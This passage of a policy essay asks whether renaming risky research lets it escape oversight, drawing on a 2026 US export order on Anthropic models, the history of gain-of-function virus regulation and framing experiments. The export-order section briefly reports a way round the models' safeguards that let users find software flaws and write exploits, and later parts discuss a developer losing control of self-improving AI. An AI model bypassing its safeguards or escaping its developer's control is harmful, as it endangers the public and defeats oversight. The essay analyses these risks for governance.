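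According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce gave two legal grounds, a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule against exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching foreign military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce did not explain in its letter which military-intelligence uses the models would assist. The letter also covered nationals of every foreign country, although the intelligence rule concerns a specific group of countries that includes China and Russia.

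Press accounts cited by Mayer Brown gave a more specific reason. An American company had reportedly told senior officials about a way round the models' safeguards that let users have the models find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, quotes an unnamed official who said that Anthropic had refused an earlier request to pause the release, and that the models should stay restricted until the government had strengthened its own defences. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and argued that the same standard would "essentially halt" new releases by every frontier developer, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

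Neither the order's legal grounds nor the reported reason for it concerned self-improvement, so its timing soon after Anthropic's essay is weak evidence that the essay prompted it. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) discussed both the essay and the order and thought the essay mattered more. Many people in AI consider the phrase "recursive self-improvement" alarming, but it evidently sounds mild to some security specialists. Goldstein called it an "anodyne term" for what might happen.

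Wording did matter to the legal argument, because Commerce had to treat using a model as an export. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer, but not the model's code or weights (the numbers it learned in training). The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and a bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access. Commerce could reply that foreign labs can distil a model by training their own models on its answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear, while the Harvard essay described the authority as novel and uncertain. A customer sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

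The Commerce Department ended the order after 18 days, before a court could rule on the matter. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* records that on 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos 5, and that on 30 June it ended the order entirely.

### Security and safety

The Commerce order controlled who could use the models, not what Anthropic did with them. An American researcher at Anthropic could lawfully have run thousands of Mythos agents to build the next model, while a Canadian colleague on a work visa would have needed a licence to ask Mythos to correct an email. The order might have slowed automated research by excluding some staff, but only as a side effect.

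The order had some safety value, because restricting access reduced the chance of serious misuse if people could get round the models' safeguards. The government also acted within days of the release, much faster than it could have passed a new safety law. But the main concern about self-improvement is that the developer could lose control of its own systems, and keeping a model away from outsiders does not prevent that. Restricting access could even leave the developer with more computing power for internal research.

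Other uses of security language in 2026 were similarly about access or supply. In April, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused groups, mainly Chinese ones, of extracting the abilities of American models on an industrial scale, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The remedy for theft is to protect the models better, which can leave their developers free to go faster. A month earlier, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026). That label concerns whether the government can depend on a supplier rather than the supplier's ability to control its models.

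Officials can also use security language to argue against oversight. Truthdig's opinion article *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) contends that by treating American leadership in AI as a security imperative, the administration can oppose any slowdown as dangerous. The Genesis order uses similar reasoning when it describes a "race for global technology dominance". But security officials could also decide that a lab unable to control its agents is a threat, and the June order's tests could give them relevant evidence. Representative Ro Khanna's planned bill would combine the two concerns. Stan reports that it would seek export controls and enforceable agreements to deter China from building dangerous AI, along with a domestic ban on self-improving models.

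### Governments that changed their words

The clearest case of a state relabelling AI is the opposite of what the escape hypothesis predicts. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence". Federal websites began to use "SI", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

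Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, and a senator and a representative have proposed banning such systems. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that the administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. When the administration uses this dramatic term, it is therefore not distinguishing a more dangerous kind of system from other AI.

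OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the day of the order. They promised internal risk reviews, outside audits and independent board review of the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). These checks could cover automated AI research if a company includes it in its reviews, but the accord is voluntary. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the industry may also get to set up its own body for safety and security standards. According to a November Associated Press report carried by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), officials at the renamed centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. "Super intelligence",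 the most dramatic official name for AI so far, has come with promises from companies but no new legal duties.

Officials have also deliberately adopted milder language. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American AI Safety Institute CAISI, removing "safety" from its name, and complained that regulation had held innovators back. Kratsios recalled in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that Vice President Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". These officials openly linked a change of emphasis to lighter regulation, but they were talking about AI in general.

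No public evidence shows that the American, Chinese, British or EU authorities described automated AI research in industrial terms to spare it from review. Such evidence might be an early draft of the Genesis order with a passage on self-improvement that someone later cut, or a memo advising officials to avoid the term because it would attract regulation. The published texts also fit a simpler explanation, that their drafters were thinking about fusion, factories and hackers and gave little thought to AI that improves AI.

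## What the term gain of function did to the oversight of virus research

American oversight of virus research allows a rough test of whether risky work gets less review under a milder name and more under a harsher one. Between 2012 and 2026, officials repeatedly changed both the label for the riskiest experiments and its definition, while virologists kept doing many of the same kinds of work. The term "gain of function" itself began as neutral laboratory jargon and later became an accusation.

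In biology, "gain of function" covers any genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, an article on dual-use research, cites pest-resistant crops and microbes that make human insulin as examples. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) notes that American policy has mostly used the term much more narrowly, for studies of pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

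### Two flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, reported altering H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed between people. The teams had needed only a few changes to the virus's proteins, and some scientists feared that anybody with basic laboratory skills could repeat them.

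The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, had paid for both studies. A federal advisory board first recommended publishing the papers with some details removed, then voted in 2012 to publish them in full, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*. Journalists and officials began calling this kind of work "gain of function". In Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024), Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, calls the phrase "a terrible, terrible term" and says people created it "just to pick something".

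The oversight policy that the government issued in 2012 did not depend on the term. It covered "dual-use research of concern", which it defined with two lists. One contained 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. The other contained seven outcomes, summarised by Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning dangerous gain of function*:

- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
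- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct agent

A project needed special oversight if it used something on the first list and its researchers could reasonably expect something on the second, regardless of what they called the project.

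### The 2014 pause and the work it caught

Virologists and their critics argued about the ferret papers for three years before the government stopped paying for such work. In the summer of 2014, a federal laboratory potentially exposed dozens of its staff to anthrax, six vials of smallpox virus turned up in an unsecured NIH storeroom, and news broke that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had accidentally shipped a dangerous flu virus. That July, about 20 people, most of them academics, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and called for proper assessments of risks and benefits. Hundreds of scientists signed their statement, and hundreds signed a rival one expressing confidence in existing safety standards.

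That October the White House paused new federal funding for research that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH's infectious-disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions identifying projects it believed the pause covered.

As written, this was far narrower than the biological term, because it named only three kinds of virus and two kinds of change. Virologists still complained that it covered ordinary work. Christopher Brooke of the University of Illinois told Undark that one of his grants was on hold for a few months, although the work used a low-risk flu strain. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins had to stop all of his laboratory's seasonal flu work. He had not proposed to make a new virus, and suspects that reviewers misunderstood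 the project. These are the scientists' own accounts, but Undark reports that officials later judged some of the paused flu projects low-risk.

The timing suggests that the label alone did not cause the pause. The ferret studies had carried it since 2011, and concern about the misuse of genetic engineering goes back to the early 1970s, as Kelle and Dando (2026) note in *Gain-of-function virology as dual-use research of concern*. The accidents of 2014 made the problem urgent, but none of them involved a gain-of-function experiment. On their own, they might have led the government only to tighten the rules for storing and shipping samples, which it did. The existing argument about gain of function helps explain why it also stopped flu and coronavirus experiments.

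### Narrower labels

In 2016 the same advisory board proposed a smaller category, "gain-of-function research of concern", for work that could produce a pathogen both highly virulent and likely to spread uncontrollably among people. The American Academy of Microbiology brought together scientists with differing views, who agreed that such research makes up a very small fraction of all biological research (Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues, 2023, *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*). Michael Imperiale, a virologist who sat on the board, told Undark that perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do it.

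In December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, replaced the pause with a framework that dropped "gain of function" from its name and covered "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen was one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably in humans and to cause significant illness or death. It became "enhanced" if researchers made it more transmissible or more virulent. Viruses found in nature did not count, however dangerous. NIH sent proposals that it thought met the definition to an HHS committee whose members were anonymous.

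By 2022 NIH had sent the committee three proposals, all on influenza. Upworthy Science's *Are the gains from gain-of-function research worth the risks?* reports, citing NIH, that only two were funded. No other department set up its own review process.

The milder name may not explain the drop from 18 letters to three reviews, because much else changed too. The letters went to projects already under way, while the framework applied to proposals. The framework was broader than the pause in one way, since it covered any pathogen that met its test, but it set a higher bar for danger. Some researchers had also left the field or avoided risky proposals. Seema Lakdawala, a virologist now at Emory University, cut back her work with dangerous pathogens in 2015, but two years later campus police still confiscated a shipment of weakened flu viruses from her laboratory. Her university eventually acknowledged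 that the viruses were not dangerous.

NIH rejected researchers' description of their work in a later proposal. In 2021 a team found a region of the Covid-19 virus that tended to acquire mutations as the virus spread. The team made a weakened copy of the original Wuhan strain and added the mutations. The mutated copy grew better in dishes and made animals sicker, though it still grew less well than the original strain. In February 2022 the team asked NIH for money to find out why the mutations had this effect. The researchers argued that the special review should not apply because their weakened virus could not compete with the strains already infecting people everywhere, but NIH overruled them.

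The team submitted its safety documents in January 2024, after more than a year of exchanges with officials, and learned in July that the committee had rejected the proposal. One reason was that, after so long, the results might no longer be useful. The researcher who told Undark this spoke anonymously, and HHS would not discuss the details. Imperiale, who saw a description of the project, could not say whether it crossed the line but thought the process was far too slow.

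### The EcoHealth grant

The most disputed classification came earlier, during the pause. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, received an NIH grant in 2014 to study how bat coronaviruses might come to infect people, and passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The researchers planned to build chimeras, viruses that combine parts of different strains. They would take a bat virus called WIV1 and replace its spike, the protein a coronavirus uses to attach to a cell, with the spikes of related bat viruses.

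In May 2016 staff at NIH's infectious-disease institute read EcoHealth's yearly report and wrote that the planned SARS-like and MERS-like chimeras appeared to fall under the pause. Peter Daszak, EcoHealth's president, disagreed in a letter of 8 June, arguing that nobody had shown WIV1 to infect people or make them ill, and that similar chimeras had proved less harmful to mice than the SARS virus itself. He also proposed that if any chimera grew more than ten times as well as the parent virus, the team would stop working with it and tell the institute.

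The institute agreed on 7 July that the pause did not cover the work, and wrote the tenfold condition into the grant. Neither side had tried to avoid the term "gain of function". Daszak thanked the institute's staff and said he was very happy that the "Gain of Function research funding pause" no longer applied to the project.

The wording of the pause allowed both readings. It named SARS viruses without specifying whether these included their relatives in bats, or what a virus had to be more harmful than. The same chimera could be less harmful than the SARS virus but more harmful than WIV1. The tenfold condition made WIV1 the baseline but set a high threshold. A chimera could grow eight times as well as WIV1, a substantial gain, without meeting it.

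In a later experiment, the Wuhan laboratory gave WIV1 and several chimeras to mice with the human version of the receptor that these viruses use. During the first days, lungs infected with some chimeras held well over ten times as much viral genetic material as those infected with WIV1, and mice given one of the chimeras became sicker. NIH told Congress in October 2021 that EcoHealth should have reported this result at once. The agency called the result unexpected and said it had not sent the work for review under the 2017 framework because nobody had shown that these bat viruses infected people.

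EcoHealth replied that it had reported the experiment in 2018. It argued that the tests had counted viral genes, not measured how well live virus grows, and that the difference had disappeared by the end of the experiment. The dispute was now about how to measure the work rather than what to call it, even though the condition contained a number.

In January 2023 the HHS inspector general found that NIH had recognised the potential risks of the research but had not monitored the grant effectively, and that EcoHealth had submitted one progress report almost two years late. Later in 2023 HHS barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years, and in January 2025 it barred EcoHealth and Daszak for five. The viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19 to have been its source, so the case does not show how the pandemic began.

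NIH's own staff noticed this research from a description of the experiments, so a milder name did not hide it. It avoided the pause because the funder accepted the applicant's reading of an unclear rule. The applicant also proposed the limit and was responsible for reporting when it had crossed that limit, much as AI companies write and apply their own thresholds.

### The charge of relabelling and the scientists' reply

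In 2021 Anthony Fauci, then head of NIH's infectious-disease institute, told the Senate that NIH had never funded gain-of-function research at the Wuhan institute. That October, NIH replaced the general explanation of the term on its website with a page about enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Critics accused NIH of changing the definition to protect its officials. In May 2024 Lawrence Tabak, NIH's principal deputy director, told a House subcommittee that whether NIH had funded such research there depended on the definition. He said "yes, we did" in the generic sense of the term, but added that generic gain-of-function research was harmless and unregulated.

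Many biologists reply that the generic sense is useless for regulation. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* (2021) points out that even growing cells in a dish gives them a chance to mutate and gain some function. It proposes worrying about pathogens' ability to infect new hosts, spread, cause disease, and escape medical treatments. Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale (2023), in *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments*, complain that the phrase now suggests recklessness, although experiments of this kind helped to establish that genes are made of DNA. Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, likewise treat gain of function as a general method, which scientists use alongside experiments that remove functions from a pathogen.

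The scientists are right about the term, and the narrower definition was already four years old when Fauci used it, so NIH did not invent it for his answer. But most people who heard him would not have known which definition he meant, so a denial that was correct under the regulatory definition could still mislead those who used the ordinary one. The critics' complaint about relabelling was weaker than their complaint that the agency funding the research had decided whether it needed outside review.

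### From review to prohibition

In May 2024 the Biden administration published a policy that would have combined and widened the earlier rules. For dual-use research, it lengthened the list of pathogens and toxins from 15 to more than 100 and the list of outcomes from seven to nine. It renamed the riskiest category again, to "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential", and explicitly included work that gave pandemic potential to a pathogen that lacked it. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review, though the rules were narrower than an earlier proposal.

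No project went through the new process. Universities had prepared for it to start on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an order directing officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

The White House's order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) revived the old term as "dangerous gain-of-function research". A University of Maine notice quotes the definition, which covers research on an infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility". The research also had to involve one of the seven outcomes from 2012 and be capable of causing significant harm to society. The definition was no longer limited to the list of 15 agents, so the same outcomes now applied to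 every pathogen.

In June 2025 NIH announced that it would end its support for such projects in certain foreign countries and suspend the rest. It suspended 40, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards and reported that an NIH official had flagged 172 more awards of all kinds for possible suspension. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause the kind of sudden pandemic that had prompted the debate. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) protested on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions included work long recognised as essential to public health.

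People who wanted strict rules were also unhappy. The order had called for a replacement policy within 120 days, by early September 2025. Later that month, the magazine Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had passed and that NIH seemed to still be funding risky virus research. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on the new policy, called the delay "very disappointing".

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), finally appeared in July 2026. It bans federal funding for work with any biological agent if the work seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. Work that "could potentially" produce such an outcome is eligible for funding if an independent federal panel finds that it does not meet the definition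 of banned work. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the government has replaced a list of regulated pathogens with a test of consequences.

| Policy | Organisms covered | Changes that counted | Projects affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 dual-use policy | 15 agents and toxins | Seven outcomes | No public total |
| 2014 pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | More harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals | 18 letters to 14 institutions |
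| 2017 framework | Potential pandemic pathogens | More transmissible or more virulent | Three reviews by 2022 |
| 2024 policy | More than 100 agents, plus any potential pandemic pathogen | Nine outcomes, plus greater pandemic potential | None, because an order replaced it |
| 2025 order | Any infectious agent or toxin | The seven outcomes of 2012, with significant harm to society | 40 suspended, 172 more awards flagged |
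| 2026 policy | Any biological agent | The same seven, including a substantial risk of one | Suspensions continue until agencies have new procedures |

A researcher cannot avoid the new policy by leaving out the words "gain of function", because its categories are defined by outcomes. But the researcher still makes the first classification. Anyone applying for federal money must state in writing whether the project falls into either category, and the university must certify the answer. The panel may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. Even if it audited the full quarter at random, a false answer would have a 75 per cent chance of avoiding the audit, although funding agencies also check the answers for every proposal they are considering. A laboratory that violates the policy can lose its current federal funding and up to five years of future grants.

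Microbiologists objected that the categories were too broad. ASM (2026) warned that stopping all the research they describe would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had helped to organise the 2014 meeting in Cambridge and still favours stricter controls, said that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that agencies were supposed to explain by mid-November how they would apply the policy. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page said that the flagged projects would stay paused until NIH had its own procedures.

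### What a keyword search would find

Godbold and colleagues tested how well the term "gain of function" identifies the research that officials worry about. They collected 20,099 papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, with the term in the title or abstract. Nearly three-quarters were about human genes, in cancer for example, and mentioned no microbe. After sorting the rest with software and by hand, they found 145 that seemed to concern the dangerous kind of research. Of these, 59 were reviews or commentary, and most of the others were about drug resistance. Only 15 papers, about one in every 1,340 collected, described experiments that met the official criteria.

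Searching for the term would also miss most of what the team was looking for. Since 2005 some of the researchers have catalogued genes that help microbes cause disease, partly so that companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA. In that collection they found 62 papers in which scientists moved such a gene into a different species of microbe and showed that it gave the recipient a harmful ability. Only 12 used "gain of function" in the title or abstract, so a keyword search would have missed the other 50, or about 81 per cent.

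That percentage describes one specialised collection, not all risky research. Most of the 62 experiments met the official criterion of making an agent more harmful, but in some the microbe gained only the ability to stick to cells, which the team does not count. The team also did not test whether the results could seriously harm society, which is the other half of the official definition. The scientists were probably not hiding anything, since some of the experiments that Godbold and colleagues describe date from the 1990s, long before the term became controversial.

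The official criteria make some of these experiments seem more dangerous than they are. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis takes 18 to 54 hours to divide and requires an expensive high-containment laboratory, so researchers often move one of its genes into a harmless relative that divides every two to five hours. The relative may then survive better inside immune cells, which counts as gaining a harmful function, even though the researchers chose it partly to avoid handling the tuberculosis bacterium. A rule based only on the direction of the change can penalise the safer method.

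Specialists also disagreed when they used official criteria instead of the keyword. Three of them, each with at least 15 years' experience, judged 22 virus studies. They agreed that nine were dangerous gain of function and six were not, and split on the other seven. One study, in which researchers put a gene from a sheep and goat virus into the smallpox vaccine virus, appears twice in the published results, once as a unanimous yes and once as a two-to-one split. The specialists had an advantage over officials because they were reading finished papers, while a funding agency has to decide before anybody knows how the experiment will turn out.

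*Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), a summary by a scientist who has long worked with several members of the team, concludes that reviewers should ask what a gene does to its host and ignore the authors' wording. Policies since 2012 have in principle done this. The study therefore gives more reason to avoid using a fashionable term to trigger review than to believe that anyone has escaped the existing rules by avoiding such a term.

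### A rule that ignores names

Names matter even less under two arms-control treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, whatever their origin. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion.

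Under the chemical weapons treaty, a waterworks may keep tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but an army that puts it in a bomb has made a chemical weapon. The ban applies even though chlorine is not on the treaty's lists, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors check. Governments added the Novichok nerve agents to those lists only after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, but the attack had still violated the treaty. A state therefore cannot avoid the ban by inventing a new poison or renaming an old one.

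Someone still has to find out what the research is for. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it, partly behind a civilian organisation. The treaty's definition left no loophole, but the Soviet Union could misdescribe the programme for years because nobody could check.

The criterion also does little about accidents. The ethical analysis *Gain-of-Function Research* points out that the debate about dual-use research was mostly about deliberate misuse, while the gain-of-function debate is also about accidental escapes of dangerous pathogens. The treaty did not prohibit the ferret researchers' work because their purpose was peaceful. An AI company that automates its research to sell better models also has a peaceful purpose. A rule based on purpose would cover a government building AI for an illegal attack,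 but not a company that lost control of a model it had built for commercial reasons.

### How far the comparison carries to AI

The American government has controlled risky virus research mainly by deciding what to pay for. This gives it great power over universities. The 2026 policy requires institutions with federal life-science funding to report risky projects funded by others as well. But the policy cannot ban privately funded work, and the Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens is done in the private sector. Frontier AI labs get most of their money from investors and customers. Withdrawing a grant would hardly slow them, so a comparable pause would need either a new law or the companies' consent.

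Reviewers of virus research can also intervene before lab work begins, by rejecting a proposal that names the virus, the change and the test. The 2026 policy exempts purely computational work in most cases and applies once a project includes plans to create or modify the organism. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will only monitor AI in biology for now. Automated AI research has no later physical step at which a reviewer could intervene, because running the computation is the research.

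The work is also harder to divide into experiments. EcoHealth's condition compared each chimera with one parent virus. Suppose a lab applied the same tenfold limit to its AI but compared each version only with the one before. No single 15 per cent improvement would come near the limit, but twenty in a row would make the system about 16 times better. The comparison needs a fixed baseline, like the 2024 level OpenAI uses to measure its researchers' output.

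Pathogen lists are the part of this history that is hardest to apply to AI. For more than a decade, American officials could start with named pathogens whose effects doctors had seen in patients. This made the dual-use rules easy to apply, though a list could omit something dangerous. AI has no equivalent of smallpox to list, and a general model that helps with research can also write emails. The nearest substitute is a threshold for computing power, which is as easy to check but can also miss a dangerous system. When officials dropped the list of pathogens and relied on outcomes alone, they suspended tuberculosis studies and left even supporters of regulation unsure what was banned. Lawmakers who try to define self-improving AI by its outcomes would face the same difficulty, with less experience of the harm they want to prevent.

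## What experiments and studies of framing show

In virus research, officials often changed labels and rules together, so it is hard to tell how much effect the labels had on their own. Experiments can isolate the effect of wording by randomly dividing people into groups and giving each group the same problem in different words. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference in their answers probably comes from the wording. Such experiments show that wording can change people's choices a great deal. However, several of the main experiments on AI measured what people think of the technology, not what they want governments to do about it.

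### The disease problem

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known framing experiment in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain programme was chosen by 72 per cent. A second group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose the certain programme.

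The options were the same for both groups, since saving 200 people out of 600 means 400 die. The wording alone made a difference of 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people tend to avoid risks when they think about gains and accept them when they think about losses.

The 50-point effect in the disease problem is a poor guide to the effect of calling automated AI research "self-improvement". Political scientists distinguish equivalence frames, which express the same information in different ways, from emphasis frames, which draw attention to different considerations. The disease problem uses equivalence frames. The two descriptions of automated AI research are closer to emphasis frames, because the self-improvement description usually includes a warning about loss of control that the industrial one omits. A person who wants more regulation after reading that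 warning may be responding sensibly to a new argument.

### Frames that compete

Most early experiments showed each person only one frame, but in politics people usually hear several. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested combinations of frames in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), using disputes over limits on a city's growth and over a hate group's right to hold a rally. A persuasive argument moved opinion when people heard it alone, but equally persuasive arguments from both sides tended to cancel out. How strong an argument seemed mattered more than how often people heard it, and a weak argument could backfire when a strong one opposed it.

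In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that people who heard competing arguments some time apart often gave more weight to the latest one.

By the summer of 2026, Americans who followed the news could read both the labs' accounts of recursive self-improvement (RSI) and critics' complaints of hype. Chong and Druckman's results suggest that changing one company's wording would have less effect in that debate than in an experiment where participants see only one frame. The effect could be larger among people who hear only one description, who may include lab employees applying their company's own thresholds.

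### Public image and institutions

Framing can also affect regulation without changing many people's opinions, by changing which institution deals with an issue. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed this idea in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They use "image" to mean the way people understand a policy and "venues" to mean the institutions with authority over it.

Nuclear power is one of their main examples. In the 1950s people associated it with progress and cheap electricity, and a small group of officials and members of Congress both promoted and regulated it. As critics drew attention to its dangers, other congressional committees, the courts and state governments became involved. Critics then had more places to make their case, which worsened nuclear power's image and brought in still more institutions. A modest change in image could therefore lead to a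 large change in policy.

*The case for policy-relevant conservation science* gives a more recent example. The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds, a British charity, wanted the European Union to ban the trade in wild birds. Its first argument, that the trade was bad for animal welfare, did not persuade decision-makers. After an imported parrot died, apparently from bird flu, the charity argued for the same ban by presenting the trade as a disease risk, and the EU stopped the imports. But the parrot's death was also new evidence of danger, so this case has the same weakness as the history of AI bills in 2026, in which events and warnings arrived together.

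On this theory, a committee on economic growth might take an interest in a lab's AI agents if people see them as a productivity tool, and a committee on national security might do so if people see them as a possible threat. A public opinion poll could miss this effect entirely.

### One system under several names

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) changed almost nothing but a label. In their first experiment, 397 people, mostly in Britain, each saw one of ten terms, such as "computer program", "robot" or "artificial intelligence", and rated whatever they thought it referred to. Only about 40 people saw each term.

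People thought humans could control a "computer program" more easily than "artificial intelligence". The choice of term accounted for 14 per cent of the variation in ratings of controllability and 44 per cent in familiarity. People also thought a "robot" was more controllable than "artificial intelligence", so the pattern is not simply that dull terms reassure people and dramatic terms alarm them. The term made no significant difference when people judged whether the system would do better than a human at 13 tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness.

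In the second experiment, 622 people read about either a human manager or a system with one of six names, which assigned maintenance work or evaluated an employee's phone calls. Overall, people considered the decision fairer if an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" made it than if "artificial intelligence" did. They also trusted both of these, and a "robot", more than "artificial intelligence". But the name showed no effect on a seven-question measure of how just the procedure was. The "sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of any system for evaluating employees and the worst for assigning work, so the direction of the effect depended on the task.

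The finding about controllability is the most relevant to automated AI research, because people who think they can control a "program" may see less reason for a regulator to watch it. Langer and colleagues did not ask about regulation, though, and another study gives some reason to doubt that the effect extends to it. When researchers asked 2,000 Americans whether AI, robots or both needed careful management, the term used made no detectable difference to the answers. More than 80 per cent agreed that AI did, so a more alarming word could not have increased support much.

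### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used stronger material with far more people. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about current harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in style.

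The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These effects are small, about 6 or 7 per cent of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, the effect in the third experiment was 0.31 points and was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and the usual 5 per cent standard would produce three or four false positives on average even if all 69 effects were zero.

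Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence for some critics' fear that dramatic talk about AI distracts people from the harm it already does. Participants considered current harms more likely than existential ones, and headlines about existential risk didn't reliably reduce their concern about current harms. In the second experiment, Hoes and Gilardi also asked about support for AI governance, but their article concentrates on how people perceived the risks.

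The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this result concerns individuals and leaves open how such narratives affect institutions, funding and regulators' attention. Baumgartner and Jones would expect the larger effects in those areas, since a member of the public can worry about two dangers at once more easily than a committee can hold hearings on both at the same time.

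### Experiments on what people want done

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment that presented AI's effects on the environment as either positive or negative to a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. The positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI.

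This is some of the best experimental evidence for the escape hypothesis, because it shows that talking about AI's benefits can reduce the demand for rules. But it concerns the environment, where the danger is energy use rather than loss of control. Reading that AI helps the environment also gives people a new reason to regulate it less, which is different from reading the same facts in milder words.

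Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to see which made them want to act. They found that messages about jobs and children mobilised people most, and those about existential risk mobilised them least. The researchers work for communications and advocacy organisations, which have a practical interest in the answer. Also, a person can be willing to act without favouring any particular law.

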